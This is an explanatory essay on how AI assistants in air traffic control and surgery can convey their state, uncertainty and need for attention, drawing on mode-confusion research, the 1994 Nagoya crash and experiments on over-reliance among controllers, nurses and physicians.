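# How AI assistants in air traffic control and surgery should show their state and ask for attention

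## Two kinds of work and three things an assistant must tell people

An AI assistant in air traffic control or surgery is software that advises, warns or does limited tasks for a professional who stays responsible for the result. Controllers have had collision alerts on their screens for decades, and patient monitors have sounded alarms for at least as long. Engineers train the newer assistants on data instead of writing out every rule, and many of these assistants make proposals, such as a new route for a flight or the likely position of a duct under inflamed tissue. The professional then has to judge the proposal, often within seconds and while busy with something else. How well they do this depends a good deal on what the assistant shows about itself.

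### At the radar position

Air traffic services divide the sky into blocks of airspace called sectors, each with a controller in charge. An en-route sector contains cruising aircraft and some that are climbing to or descending from cruising altitude. The controller talks to the pilots by radio and watches a radar display that shows each aircraft as a moving symbol labeled with its callsign, altitude and speed. An instruction or permission given to a pilot, such as "climb to 36,000 feet" or "turn left ten degrees", is called a clearance. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

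An air traffic controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. En route, the minimum separation is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and two aircraft that have neither are in a loss of separation. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed twelve of them. They report that once safety is assured, controllers also aim to issue as few clearances as possible and to get flights through the sector quickly. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controllers of the two sectors negotiate its heading and level, and a controller who then delivers it differently has done the job badly.

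Air traffic controllers have little attention to spare because many things happen at once and none can be put off. Everyone in the sector normally shares one radio frequency, so only one person can speak at a time. A cruising airliner covers about eight nautical miles a minute, so two flying head-on close the 5-mile minimum separation in roughly twenty seconds. An assistant's spoken or flashing alerts compete for the attention the controller needs to listen to pilots and watch traffic.

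### In the operating room

A surgical team divides its work by role. The surgeon operates, often with a second surgeon helping. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and stable, and follows heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen on monitors. A scrub nurse passes instruments, and a circulating nurse, who is not in sterile dress, fetches supplies and keeps records. In keyhole surgery, a camera inside the body sends video to screens that the whole team can see, and the surgeon operates while watching one.

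The surgeon's difficulty is nearly the opposite of the controller's. There is usually one thing to attend to, and at critical moments the surgeon cannot turn away from it. Both hands hold instruments and must stay sterile, so the surgeon cannot reach for a mouse to question or dismiss a message. Sound is a poor alternative because monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps all have alarms, and everyone in the room hears all of them, regardless of who has to act. Anything an assistant draws on the shared screen is visible to the whole team, including people who may not know how much to trust it.

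### What the assistants do

Some assistants only warn. iTEC, the radar system that Procter and Rouncefield saw in use, includes conflict detection. Tools of this kind predict where aircraft will be and flag pairs that may lose separation within a set time. Controllers' opinions of them varied. One recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts shown for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, while another estimated that a tool performed well 90% of the time and had learned where to be wary of it. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews a more unusual warning system, FETA, which tracks a pilot's eyes. It compares the pilot's gaze with the habits of sixteen experienced airline pilots and calls out "check speed" when the pilot has neglected the airspeed indicator for too long. In a simulator trial with five pilots, FETA drew their eyes to the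 instruments, but it also slightly increased workload and speed errors in the easier scenarios.

Other assistants recommend actions. HARVIS, also in the review by Causse and colleagues, compares a plane's approach to landing with limits that expert pilots supplied, and suggests abandoning the landing when the plane deviates too far from them. Seven professional pilots made better and faster decisions with it in a simulator, though their overall mental workload did not fall significantly.

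A third group of assistants can act on its own within limits. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system for the Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace. The centre's current tools detect conflicts but don't propose solutions. ARGOS would propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. CODA, a research assistant for en-route controllers, can take over non-critical aircraft. Researchers commonly rate surgical robots' autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 1, a robot might filter out hand tremor. At level 2, it performs a specific subtask under continuous supervision. At level 3, it performs longer sequences while the surgeon monitors and steps in when needed. Levels 4 and 5 need little or no human involvement.

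Finally, some assistants converse. CASSY, a cockpit assistant from the 1990s, could already hold a simple dialogue with the pilot about a discrepancy, and large language models have widened the range of topics such systems can discuss. The recent AdaptiveCoPilot uses a language model to adjust spoken, written and visual guidance to the pilot's measured workload, and eight licensed pilots have tried it in a virtual-reality cockpit. Trials with five, seven or eight pilots are far too small to show that an idea is safe, though they can show that it is workable.

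### What was in use in late 2026

The best-known deployment is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a planning tool that predicts congestion and proposes changes to schedules and routes, chiefly before aircraft depart. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a press release of 22 June from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), announced a contract with the company Air Space Intelligence for software that includes SMART. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported that the first operations would be in en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Operations began around Washington, D.C., on 21 September, and on 10 November the FAA extended the tool to all 22 of its en-route centres.

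The software's recommendations go through FAA staff rather than straight to a cockpit. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. The FAA's information sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the system a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation.

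Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised as much on 15 September, saying that AI would at first inform controllers and make no operational decisions independently, and that its arrival would be "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Eight weeks later, SMART covered every en-route centre in the country. That was faster than Duffy had described, although a tool that plays no part in keeping aircraft separated can reasonably be introduced faster than one that does.

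More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation, and that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. If the 90 days began at launch, the expansion came on day 50. The FAA's published results cover 180 rerouted flights, fewer than four a day, with average savings of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency, not safety.

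The promise of human oversight establishes who decides, but a local manager may still be unable to tell a strong recommendation from a weak one after it has come through two other offices. Airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground, had a similar worry about the same company's technology. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines recalled in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to convince them that the tool was an aid and would not "run rogue."

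Planning tools leave time for that judgement. A manager weighing a reroute before departure can ask a colleague or check the weather again, and if the plan turns out badly the usual result is delay, because a controller still separates the aircraft. A tool at the controller's position works on aircraft already in the sector, minutes or seconds from a problem. Progress on these tools was more modest as of late 2026. NATS (2026), the UK's main air traffic provider, described iTEC as part of its live operation at Swanwick in June, while it showed more advanced automation in its research laboratory. The laboratory work included Project Bluebird, whose AI agents for controlling traffic had failed an initial live test. Writing for CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body, the team attributed the failure to processing power.

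Surgical research is at an even earlier stage, at least for software that scores surgeons' technique. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (Barati, Ramirez Campos and Doyle, 2026) rated the maturity of 92 studies of such software. Seventy-one were at the proof-of-concept stage, only two had got beyond laboratory validation, and 23 had shown their software working in real time. The two raters at first agreed on the maturity of only 62 studies, but they mostly disagreed over where proof of concept ends and laboratory validation begins, which hardly alters the overall result. A bigger limitation is that software that grades technique is a different product from an overlay that marks anatomy during an operation, so the figures should not be generalized to surgical AI as a whole.

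### State, uncertainty and need for attention

Any assistant must tell people three things. The first is its state, meaning whether it is active, what it is doing, and which aircraft or part of the image it is acting on. The second is its uncertainty, meaning how far its output could be wrong in ways that would change the decision. The third is whether a person must look at something, what it is, and how soon they must look.

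Suppose two airliners, both level at 35,000 feet, will cross paths in eight minutes, and a controller's assistant proposes turning one of them ten degrees left. A mark beside each label shows that the assistant is tracking both aircraft and that the turn is only a proposal. Without the mark, the controller might think the pilot already has the instruction. The assistant predicts that without a turn the aircraft will pass 6 nautical miles apart, but the wind could make it anything from 4 to 8. The range changes the decision because the minimum is 5, and "6" alone would make the crossing look safe. A small turn will be enough for the next three minutes, and after that a larger one will be needed. The controller is listening to another pilot's readback, so the assistant can delay its message twenty seconds until that finishes, but it must deliver the message while a small turn is still enough.

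In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon must be sure that the duct about to be cut is the one that drains the gallbladder and not the main bile duct, which runs close by and which the patient needs. An assistant colours the area where it locates the main duct. It shows its state by colouring only while it can follow the live image and stopping when smoke hides the view, because colour left over from two seconds ago would mark the wrong tissue. It shows its uncertainty at the edge of the coloured area, which may be sharp where the tissue is clean and vague where inflammation covers it. It needs the surgeon's attention if a clip comes towards the coloured area, and it has to give that warning before the clip closes, without covering the tissue the surgeon is trying to see.

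Which message matters most depends on the type of assistant. For a system that only warns, the main difficulty is calling for attention. When an assistant makes recommendations, people mainly need to know how sure to be of them. Once an assistant can act by itself, showing its state becomes critical, because it and the controller may both be handling the same aircraft, or each may be leaving it to the other.

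### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

All three messages support situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The controller described above perceives two symbols, understands that the aircraft are converging at the same level, and anticipates the crossing. A person can fail at any of these steps, as when a controller sees both aircraft but doesn't notice that they share an altitude.

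Automation can reduce this awareness. People who have only been watching a system do the work tend to be slow to detect a problem and slow to take over, which is known as being out of the loop. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes this to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the loss of mental engagement from not doing the task oneself. She cites a study that found 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. These accidents show how the failures happen, but they cannot show that automation made flying more dangerous on balance, because the count leaves out accidents that automation prevented.

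Endsley argues that the more automation there is and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to step in. She calls this the automation conundrum. Designers also cannot count on people to notice when they have lost awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly with objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent. If people cannot tell when they have lost track of events, a display that shows information only when asked will often show it too late.

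### Why a learned system is harder to predict

A conventional autopilot follows rules that its engineers wrote down. If a pilot sets it to hold 35,000 feet, it does, and the manual lists the conditions under which it disconnects. It still surprises pilots, because the rules are many and interact in ways that rarely come up. But after a surprise, an instructor can point to the rule that caused it.

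A learned system has no such list. Its developers give it many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs fit them. Even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system depends on. An assistant that has learned to find the bile duct might be using the duct's shape, or it might be using the colour of the fat around it, which would work well until the fat looked different in some patient. Users therefore have to work out the system's limits from experience, and Endsley notes that they often get them wrong. They learn especially little from experience about rare cases, where their own professional judgement matters most.

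The system may also change. Retraining can improve it overall but alter its behaviour in a situation that a controller had learned to handle, perhaps without the controller being told. An assistant that adapts to its user's measured workload may also behave differently in two identical traffic situations because the controller was tired in one of them. This is mostly a future problem in surgical skill assessment, where 84 of the 92 models that Barati and colleagues reviewed did not adjust to the individual user. It is already a design question in air traffic control, because CODA's level of automation depends partly on the controller's measured brain activity, sweat response and pulse.

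## When a professional's picture of the system is wrong

A controller can hold a wrong idea of an assistant's limits for months before anything exposes it. Baxter, Besnard and Riley's *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* calls this a cognitive mismatch and, following the computer scientist John Rushby, defines it as a difference between a person's mental model of a system and how the system is really working. A mental model is the person's picture of the system, which they use to explain what it has just done and predict what it will do next.

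### How people keep track of a system

Baxter and colleagues describe flying as a loop. The pilot's mental model determines which variables to watch, such as speed, altitude and thrust. The pilot reads them, forms a view of the aircraft's current state, and compares it with the state expected at that point in the flight. If the two match, the pilot goes back to reading the variables. If they don't, the pilot diagnoses the problem and makes adjustments until they match.

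A modern cockpit has too many variables for anyone to check them all while flying, so pilots learn which few normally predict the rest. They also save effort when reading each one. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, and one explained that he just checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green band and never reads the number.

These shortcuts work as long as the watched and unwatched variables move together, as they ordinarily do. When something unusual makes them diverge, the pilot acts on a picture of the system that is no longer accurate. Watching more closely may not help, because he uses the same mental model to choose which variables to watch and to predict their values. A pilot who wrongly believes that the autopilot is off has little reason to look at what it is moving, and the readings he does check may match his expectations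 for some time.

Professionals can keep a wrong picture of a system even while they are monitoring it. In an MIT experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches in an autopilot mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to a mode that holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink much too fast. Although the pilots were monitoring the approach on two sets of displays, ten of the twelve did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly below its path.

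### Real and perceived mismatches

Baxter and colleagues classify mismatches by whether they are real or only perceived, and by whether the person has detected them. The examples below are invented.

| Type of mismatch | Air traffic control (constructed) | Surgery (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, detected | A controller thinks the assistant can only propose clearances. She sees a flight descending that she has not cleared, checks, and finds that the assistant sent the clearance itself. | A surgeon thinks the overlay follows the live image. He moves the camera, sees the colour lag behind the tissue, and stops cutting until it catches up. |
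| Real, undetected | A controller thinks the assistant checks every pair of aircraft. It skips one flight whose route data are missing, and he takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no conflict. | A surgeon takes uncoloured tissue to be tissue that the assistant has checked and found safe. The assistant has left it uncoloured because it cannot classify inflamed tissue. |
| Perceived, detected | A controller thinks the assistant has overlooked a closed area, because it proposes an odd turn. The turn is correct. She switches the proposals off. | The colour disappears in smoke, as designed. The surgeon thinks the software has crashed and asks a nurse to restart it. |
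| Perceived, undetected | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is empty because nobody can perceive a mismatch without noticing it. Baxter and colleagues call a perceived mismatch a false alarm, even if no alert sounds, and warn that acting on one can create a real mismatch that nobody detects. If the controller in the table goes off shift without saying she switched the proposals off, her replacement may think they are still on. If the restart returns the overlay to its default settings, the colour may come back on a different structure.

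Designers should want every real mismatch to end up in the top row early enough for the person to diagnose it and recover. But the classification doesn't include when a mismatch is detected, and it treats detection as all or nothing. An accident in Japan shows why both omissions matter.

### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R with 271 people on board crashed while approaching Nagoya. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was supervising. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the accident from flight data and cockpit voice recordings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). At about 1,070 feet, 100 seconds before the crash, the first officer accidentally triggered a lever just below the thrust levers. This selected go-around mode, which adds thrust for a climb so that pilots can abandon a landing.

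Five seconds after the first officer's slip, the captain told him that he had triggered the lever, and two seconds later told him to disengage it. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted help returning to the normal descent path. Instead, the autopilots followed the mode that was still active and began to raise the nose.

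An A300 points its nose up or down with the stabiliser on its tail and the much smaller elevators hinged to it. The control wheel moves the elevators. Between 15 and 32 seconds, the autopilots drove the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit, while the first officer pushed the wheel forward and moved the elevators the other way. For a while the two roughly cancelled out. The aircraft resumed its descent, so the captain, who was probably judging the approach by looking at the runway, had some reason to think that pushing the wheel forward was working. He pointed out at 25 seconds, and again at 40, that the aircraft was in go-around mode.

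The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 44 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it, and he reported that he still could not push the nose down. At 52 seconds an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over at 58 seconds, pushed the wheel fully forward, and asked what was wrong. He then gave up the landing and added thrust to climb away. At 81 seconds the aircraft had stalled with its nose more than 52 degrees above the horizon, and the crash that followed killed 264 people.

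A clearer display of the mode would have given the captain no new information, because he read the mode correctly three times. In Baxter and colleagues' terms, he detected one real mismatch within five seconds but apparently never detected another, the position of the stabiliser.

The crew knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, but they also needed to know how to leave it. The commission inferred that they had pressed the button for landing mode, which could not cancel go-around mode. To leave it completely, they had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode, or disconnect the autopilots. The manual explained this badly. The display could also mislead pilots, because the words "GO AROUND" disappeared if they changed only the vertical mode, even though part of the function was still active.

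Nothing drew the crew's attention to the stabiliser either. The cockpit was dark, and the stabiliser's position indicators were on the pedestal between the seats, outside the pilots' normal view. Airbus had designed a sound that warned of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce it during automatic landings, when it sounded excessively, but Airbus went further and removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought that a continuous warning would have led the crew to suspect that something was wrong.

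The pilots may also have misunderstood what pushing the wheel would do. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought he might have expected to overpower the autopilot by hand. On the A300, force on the wheel overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser. Similar conflicts between pilot and autopilot had caused serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification, classed as "Recommended", that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. Baxter and colleagues instead attribute the missing disconnection to a cut-off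 below 1,500 feet, but the commission's account is more detailed and better supported.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors, several of which concern the crew. The first officer never told the captain that he couldn't change the mode, and the captain didn't check whether it had been changed. But the commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for such a situation, and asked for a review of the automation's design that took account of how people think under stress. According to the journalist David Learmount, the Nagoya accident finally led the FAA to review human factors in automated cockpits.

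### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion is a cognitive mismatch in which a person is wrong about which mode is active, what it does or how to leave it. Other mismatches do not involve modes, as when the surgeon in the table misreads uncoloured tissue. An automation surprise occurs when a system behaves in a way its user did not expect. A mismatch often goes unnoticed until a surprise reveals it, so a lack of surprises is poor evidence that someone understands a system.

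Most of what is known about how common these problems were among airline pilots comes from studies like *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), which surveyed pilots about the flight management system, the computer that navigates an airliner and can control its flight path. Of the 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots surveyed at one airline, 135 replied. Their replies included 28 reports of the system changing mode without a command from the crew, typically because it had reached a target or a safety limit. Six pilots reported being unable to leave the automatic approach mode. In one case, a controller told a crew to stop descending and turn left, but neither of the modes they tried would engage, so they switched off all the automation. Because only 15% of the pilots replied and the questionnaire asked for surprises, these counts show what kinds of trouble occur but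 not how often.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 of them with experience on the aircraft and six finishing their training. They asked each pilot how to abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it, and 16 of the 20 described a procedure that left it connected. Only three knew all three ways of leaving approach mode once the aircraft was following the landing beams, and seven knew none. Most answers were spoken, and a pilot who felt the levers move might well have held them back. Still, inexperience does not easily explain the gaps, because the two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks. Pilots can fly for years without needing to abort a take-off at 40 knots, so routine work never corrects what they believe about it.

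The simulator study also suggests that removing something from a display is a risky way to signal a problem. When Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, its indicator vanished from the instrument the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them exactly. A surgical overlay that disappears when smoke hides the view also relies on the surgeon to notice that something is missing.

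### Assistants that infer what the pilot intends

Baxter and colleagues suggest that software could detect mismatches by comparing the pilot's actions with stored plans to infer what the pilot is trying to achieve. It would then flag actions that don't fit. They discuss three early examples: CASSY, Hazard Monitor, and the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS). NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* describes a model of the preferred way to operate the aircraft, which the software uses to predict what the crew should do next. When an action differs from the prediction, CATS waits to flag it until the crew has run out of possible ways to reach the inferred goal.

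Baxter and colleagues report that in trials, CASSY detected all of the pilots' errors, and 94% of its inferences about their intentions were correct. But they do not give the number of pilots, flights or errors. They also do not report how often CASSY flagged a sensible action, so the detection rate is hard to judge, because an assistant that flagged everything would also detect every error. If an assistant made 50 inferences in a flight and 94% were correct, about three would be wrong, and these would matter much more in an emergency that no stored plan covered than during a quiet cruise.

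Baxter and colleagues mention only simulator tests, but CASSY also flew on a German research aircraft, according to *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*. In *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, Callantine ran CATS on recordings from a NASA Boeing 757 and gave an example of it detecting real crew errors. The example shows that detection is possible outside a simulator, but it doesn't establish a detection rate.

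The assistant's model of the pilot can also be wrong. The pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about this more than about whether they could trust AI. They expected that an assistant that wrongly inferred their intentions would give them extra work, such as dismissing unsuitable alerts, just when a change of plan had made them busy. One said of a research prototype that he would throw such a co-pilot off his flight deck. Three of the four were test pilots, who see more unfinished systems than most, but the problem they describe could plausibly affect any assistant that relies on stored plans.

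At Nagoya, an error message would have come too late to tell the crew anything new. Baxter and colleagues accept this, and propose combining error detection with some authority for the automation to act, as in Hazard Monitor. That might have saved the aircraft, but it would also have given the crew another set of modes to understand. CATS's delay in reporting errors would have been harmful too, since the stabiliser was almost at its limit 32 seconds after the first mistake.

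The uninstalled Airbus modification looks like the better remedy. It relied only on the assumption that someone pushing that hard against the autopilot should have control, and required no theory of what the pilot wanted. The same conflict could still arise below 400 feet, but a crew could learn the rule in one sentence. Controllers have no wheel to push, so the nearest equivalent would be a clearance that contradicts the assistant's plan for an aircraft. The software could treat that clearance as an order to stop acting on that flight and to show the controller that it had stopped.

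## Over-reliance and what reduces it

Over-reliance means following or trusting an assistant when its performance does not justify it. Professionals who understand an assistant quite well and know that it makes mistakes can still follow it when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, separate from trust, so a controller who says she distrusts a tool can still over-rely on it during a busy hour.

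### Errors of omission and commission

In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the assistant raised no alert and they didn't check for themselves. For example, a controller might overlook a conflict between two aircraft because the conflict detector gave no alert. An error of commission is following the assistant's wrong advice, as when a controller issues a turn it proposed that leads towards another aircraft.

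Errors of commission are easier to study because researchers can compare the advice with what the person did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs.

The standard explanation of both errors is the way people allocate limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that gives this explanation. Checking an assistant takes effort, and a controller who rechecked every pair of aircraft would gain nothing from having a conflict detector. After a few hundred correct results, the next check looks like a waste, so the controller attends to the radio instead. This is sensible nearly all the time, but when the assistant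 misses something or gives bad advice, nobody is checking the data that would reveal the error.

The attention account predicts that people under time pressure will give in to wrong advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test of this with medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing the AI's estimate. Under time pressure, that rate was about the same, although the experts' estimates were less accurate. With only 38 reversals, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a shortage of attention may not fully explain over-reliance.

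### The nurse experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran an unusually large experiment on wrong predictions, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They describe it for a wider audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

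In every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied whether the AI added nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. (Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives the gain as 50% to 60%.) The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge even those.

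"120% worse" expresses the change in participants' concern as a percentage of the gap between their average ratings for emergencies and for other patients without AI. It does not mean that they misjudged more than twice as many patients. If they rated emergencies 7 and other patients 3 on average without AI, the gap would be 4 points. A prediction that moved their concern 2 points in the right direction would be a 50% gain. One that moved it 4 points in the wrong direction would be a 100% loss, and they would rate an emergency 3, the same as a stable patient without AI.

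Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo told the university that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away." One likely reason is that participants had to express their concern as a number, and the bar supplied one, while the annotations still needed interpreting. The bar's colour may also have added to its influence. The experiment did not compare the red bar with a plainer display of the same figure, so its results do not show how much each factor mattered.

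Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI's predictions were wrong, rather than that they were lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it. A simple lack of attention does not easily explain this, because they assessed one patient at a time and the contradicting data were on the same screen. Attention could still be the explanation if people can look at a number without giving it much weight, but then freeing up a professional's time will not be enough to prevent the error.

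Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced nurses. Its headline figures also don't show whether a hospital would be better off with the tool, since that depends on how often the predictions mislead. At the middle of each range, a good prediction improves performance by 60% and a bad one worsens it by 108%. On those figures, the tool would improve average performance unless more than about 36% of its predictions were bad. Almost any tool a hospital would consider could pass that test, but Morey and his colleagues object to judging by averages because many small gains can hide a few missed emergencies.

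### Controllers with an imperfect conflict detector

An older experiment in air traffic control comes closer to an error of omission. In a simulator, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

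The simulated traffic followed a proposal known as free flight. Metzger and Parasuraman explain that pilots would have chosen their own headings, altitudes and speeds and taken primary responsibility for separation. A controller today who has just cleared a flight to climb has thought about where it is going. The controllers in the simulation had fewer reasons to engage with each aircraft, which probably made a missed conflict harder to notice.

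Imperfect aids can still be useful. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* that an aid that proposed solutions to conflicts helped at every traffic density tested, as long as its reliability stayed above a threshold. The two results are compatible because an aid can improve a controller's work over a whole shift and still make the one conflict it misses harder to find. The aids also had different functions, since a proposed solution shows the controller that a conflict exists, whereas a detector that misses a conflict gives the controller no reason to look for it.

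### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Several recent trials have measured errors of commission among physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

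Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, however, so the trial cannot show that the misled physicians would have done better without it.

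In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians gave in to wrong AI answers much more often when a cited source seemed to support the answer. In 25 decisions, the physician was right, the AI was wrong, and none of its sources seemed to support it. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of these (92%). When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the sources, so the questions with convincing citations may have been more confusing,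 but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

A more accurate assistant produces fewer such reversals. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings and harmfully misled a pathologist in 12, or 0.2% of all readings. That low rate is excellent for patients, but it is due more to the AI's accuracy than to the pathologists' ability to catch its errors, since about one error in ten harmfully misled a pathologist.

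All of these physicians were reading cases or images, and surgeons in mid-operation may behave differently. A surgeon can look at and probe the tissue, which gives her better independent evidence than a written case does, but she has less time to weigh that evidence against the colour on the screen.

### How much over-reliance the experiments create

Some of these experiments come close to encouraging over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

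A radiologist who has just seen ten correct ratings has some reason to believe the eleventh. No hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong 30% of the time, let alone half the time, as in the Pakistani trial. Researchers plant errors this often because they would otherwise need thousands of readings to observe a few. This is reasonable, but the resulting percentages should not be applied to a tool that errs once in fifty cases.

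Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) add in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that experiments usually isolate a decision from the rest of the job. On a ward, a physician misled by a wrong diagnosis might order a test that reveals the right one, but in an experiment on paper she has no such chance. Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that the physicians did not copy its output wholesale. This result doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

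Experiments may also understate the problem. People who know researchers are watching may be more careful, and most sessions last only an hour or two. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report that over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when each use was brief, and was much greater in difficult decisions than in easy ones. A controller will use an assistant for years, so laboratory figures may not always be too high.

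### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest way to measure over-reliance is to count how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong. This overcounts, because a person and an AI can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) addressed this problem in 260 simulated consultations held by thirteen family physicians. The AI produced a diagnosis in every consultation but displayed it only in some.

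When the AI was wrong, physicians' leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore overstate it, because physicians often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion. Seeing it might explain the difference of 17 percentage points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

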